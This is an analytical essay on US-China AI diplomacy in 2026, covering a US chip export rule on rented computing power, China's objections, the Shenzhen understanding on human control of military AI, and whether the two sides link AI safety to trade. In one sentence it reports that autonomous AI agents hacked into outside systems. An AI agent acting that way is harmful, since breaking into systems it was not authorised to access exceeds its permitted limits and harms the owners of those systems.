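Bessent set out the American position in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also listed farm purchases, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a new board to discuss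 investment. Each subject had its own mechanism, and Bessent did not present progress on one as a condition for progress on another.

Six days later the US Commerce Department issued a new chip rule with two main parts:

- Data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes.
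- Exporters would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington saw a high risk that someone would divert them to China.

NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the rule exempts some systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media, as well as qualifying shipments to American companies in the five countries. The rule also gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days after it takes effect to get a licence.

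Rented computing power would have been the easiest form of a chips-for-safety deal for the United States to reverse. The new rule restricts it without any Chinese concession in return. But the rule could give Washington more to offer later, because a licence requirement lets officials approve some customers and refuse others. Nobody in the administration seems to have proposed using it that way.

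Some of the people running the AI dialogue were also behind the rule. NDTV Profit reports that the Commerce Department acted at the direction of the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury Department. The timing is therefore hard to explain as one agency failing to tell another what it was doing. Domestic politics is a likelier explanation.

Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" and asked Washington to return to consultation, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Neither statement threatened the AI dialogue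 or the incident channel. But both ministries claimed that the rule departed from what the leaders had agreed, and so treated chips as part of the overall relationship, whether or not chips were on the agenda of the AI talks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued the chip rule. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and drug control and of an action plan for a stable relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi also said the two sides should keep any disagreement they could not resolve immediately from escalating. Bloomberg took this as a reference to the chip rule.

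In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to what he called "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He apparently saw no conflict between that position and talks on safety, probably because nothing in the talks so far would regulate an American company.

### An understanding that nobody wrote down

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would be a large extension of the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

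According to VOA, the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account was also much more general. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A Chinese official could accept that sentence without accepting any rule about military operations. The public evidence for the stronger version is one American official's description of the agreement.

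Bessent's description was inconsistent. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would let AI act alone in smaller operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

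Bessent explicitly separated this issue from the AI race, saying in the same interview that the agreement contained "nothing to do with competition". He also defended the limits on chips and rented computing power, and said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because people were using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. In his view, Washington could cooperate on human control while continuing to tighten its chip rules.

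Whether Bessent is right depends on what counts as human involvement. If one officer can approve an operation in which AI then picks a thousand targets, the promise barely constrains an army and hardly affects competition. Requiring a person to check every target would slow the army down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A strict rule would take away some of that advantage and slow American forces too. Bessent's claim is therefore most convincing for a version of the agreement that would change little on a battlefield. A stricter version might need a concession on another issue, or at least a way to check that the other side was complying.

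According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said in the interview that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence. He thought they were holding back because China wanted to build its own chip industry. If he was right, the US would win few safety commitments from China by offering more H200s. Beijing's anger about the new rule suggests that it cares more about rented access to better chips, though it may also have been objecting to the American claim to regulate data centres in other countries.

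### What happened after Shenzhen

UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that officials were preparing it inside the trade consultations. Three days before then, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due in November. It is unclear whether the round took place.

The number of rounds is uncertain. China's commerce ministry counted the September session as the first dialogue, but on 17 November The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that the two countries were about to hold their "first AI dialogue over safety issues". The September session may have been too small a part of a trade round for everyone to count it.

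Other talks continued after the chip rule. Naval and defence officials met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that a new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November but announced no specific agreement. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire at the end of the month. Beijing extended the suspension, although letting the ban return would have been an obvious way to carry out the threat of countermeasures.

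The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress was slow because US administration officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Disagreement within the US administration, as well as Beijing's anger about chips, could evidently delay a separate agreement.

The table classifies each step by the four choices that "linkage" can refer to. It covers only what the governments have made public, so a private understanding could change some entries.

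| Step | Which issues were in the same negotiation | Did one agreement depend on another? | Retaliation across issues | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | AI safety, with chips raised only by China | No | None known | Talks before any agreement |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons, among many summit topics | No | Minerals ban after new chip controls, but the statement stood | An easy issue first |
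| Trade truces, 2025 | Tariffs, minerals and some technology controls | Yes | Yes, by both sides | Each side eased its measures at about the same time |
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | AI, trade and investment at one summit | None published | None known | Talks before any agreement |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | AI and tariffs, but not chip controls | None published | None known | An easy issue first |
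| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Military AI, among many summit topics | None published | China threatened countermeasures over chips | A broad promise before any detail |

The trade truces are the only clear package deals in the table. The two governments linked issues when they bargained over goods, but kept AI safety largely out of the bargaining. Even when they discussed safety in the same forum as trade, they did not exchange it for other concessions, at least in public.

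### Did the AI talks survive the chip dispute?

The talks survived the first few days, since the leaders discussed AI on 19 November and promised more cooperation. Little more can be concluded while it is unknown what happened to the November round.

The safety talks went ahead even though Washington had issued a chip rule that Beijing strongly opposed. Supporters of separation could credit the decision to keep chips off the agenda, but Beijing also left the farm talks, the military talks and the minerals trade undisturbed. The safety talks would probably have survived even as part of a larger package, because in November Xi was trying to protect the whole relationship. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" and that China needed to stop further export controls. On that view, Beijing held back because it hoped to influence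 the next American decision on chips, so it was continuing the safety talks partly for the sake of chips, which is closer to linkage than to separation.

One episode is only weak evidence of whether Beijing keeps the AI talks separate from other disputes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the talks would survive nine such disputes out of ten if Beijing really kept them separate, and seven out of ten if it was willing to link them but wanted calm. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the talks survive one dispute, raise the probability of real separation from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent.

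Better evidence of separation would come from a dispute in which Beijing retaliated but chose to leave AI cooperation alone. In 2022, its retaliation over Taiwan spread to unrelated talks. The nuclear statement survived the minerals ban of 2024, but it contained nothing Beijing could suspend. Beijing could suspend an incident channel with regular tests and named officials, so the channel will be a fairer test of separation once it exists.

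The new rule has not yet had its full effect either. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, so some Chinese companies may not lose their rented computing power until at least mid-February 2027. Beijing could still react badly when that happens, even if it tolerates the announcement.

### Did the 2024 statement lead to the one in 2026?

The Shenzhen understanding looks like the next step after the Lima statement, since it applies the same principle, human control, to a wider range of decisions. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao had suggested building on the Lima statement, and Xi took part in both meetings, so China at least had the same leader throughout. The Lima statement had also shown that the two countries could take a common position on military AI without discussing chips.

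But trust built by keeping a promise, which supporters of starting small expect, cannot have played much part here. Neither government could check whether the other was keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, so by 2026 neither had learned anything about the other's reliability. The two sides had also held no formal talks on AI risks between May 2024 and September 2026. The American government had changed in that time, and the new administration, which had rejected much of Biden's AI policy, is unlikely to have agreed to something because Biden had.

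Both governments had their own reasons to favour human control. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China had called for human control of weapons in a 2021 paper on military AI. By late 2026, both had also seen OpenAI's autonomous agents hack into outside systems. Trump and Xi might easily have made the same general promise even if Biden and Xi had never met in Lima. The Lima statement probably made the wording easier to find and may have saved time.

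It is also doubtful that the second agreement was stronger than the first. It covers more decisions, but only one government described it in detail in 2026, whereas both had published the same commitment in 2024. Raising the stakes would normally make the promise more specific as well as broader, for example by listing the operations it covers. Events between Lima and Shenzhen were closer to repetition than to the gradual increase in stakes that worked in the laboratory.

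The record provides even less evidence on the hard issues. No government has publicly offered chips in return for safety commitments, so the absence of such a deal does not show that it would fail. Nor has anyone tried to follow a small AI agreement with a limit on training, and there has been no known breach of an AI agreement that could test whether a linked penalty works. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He may well be right, but he is judging the two governments' intentions, and the talks of the past two years have not tested that judgement.

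The personal relationship between Trump and Xi makes the record harder to interpret. In 2026 they met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and Trump said before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Because another summit was always a few weeks away, each leader had a reason not to spoil it, which could have protected the AI talks whether or not they were linked to other issues.

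That protection may soon weaken. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling they would press for stricter chip controls. If those controls come when no summit is near, and Beijing retaliates against them but still sends officials to discuss AI accidents, the case for keeping the two issues separate will be much stronger than it was in November.
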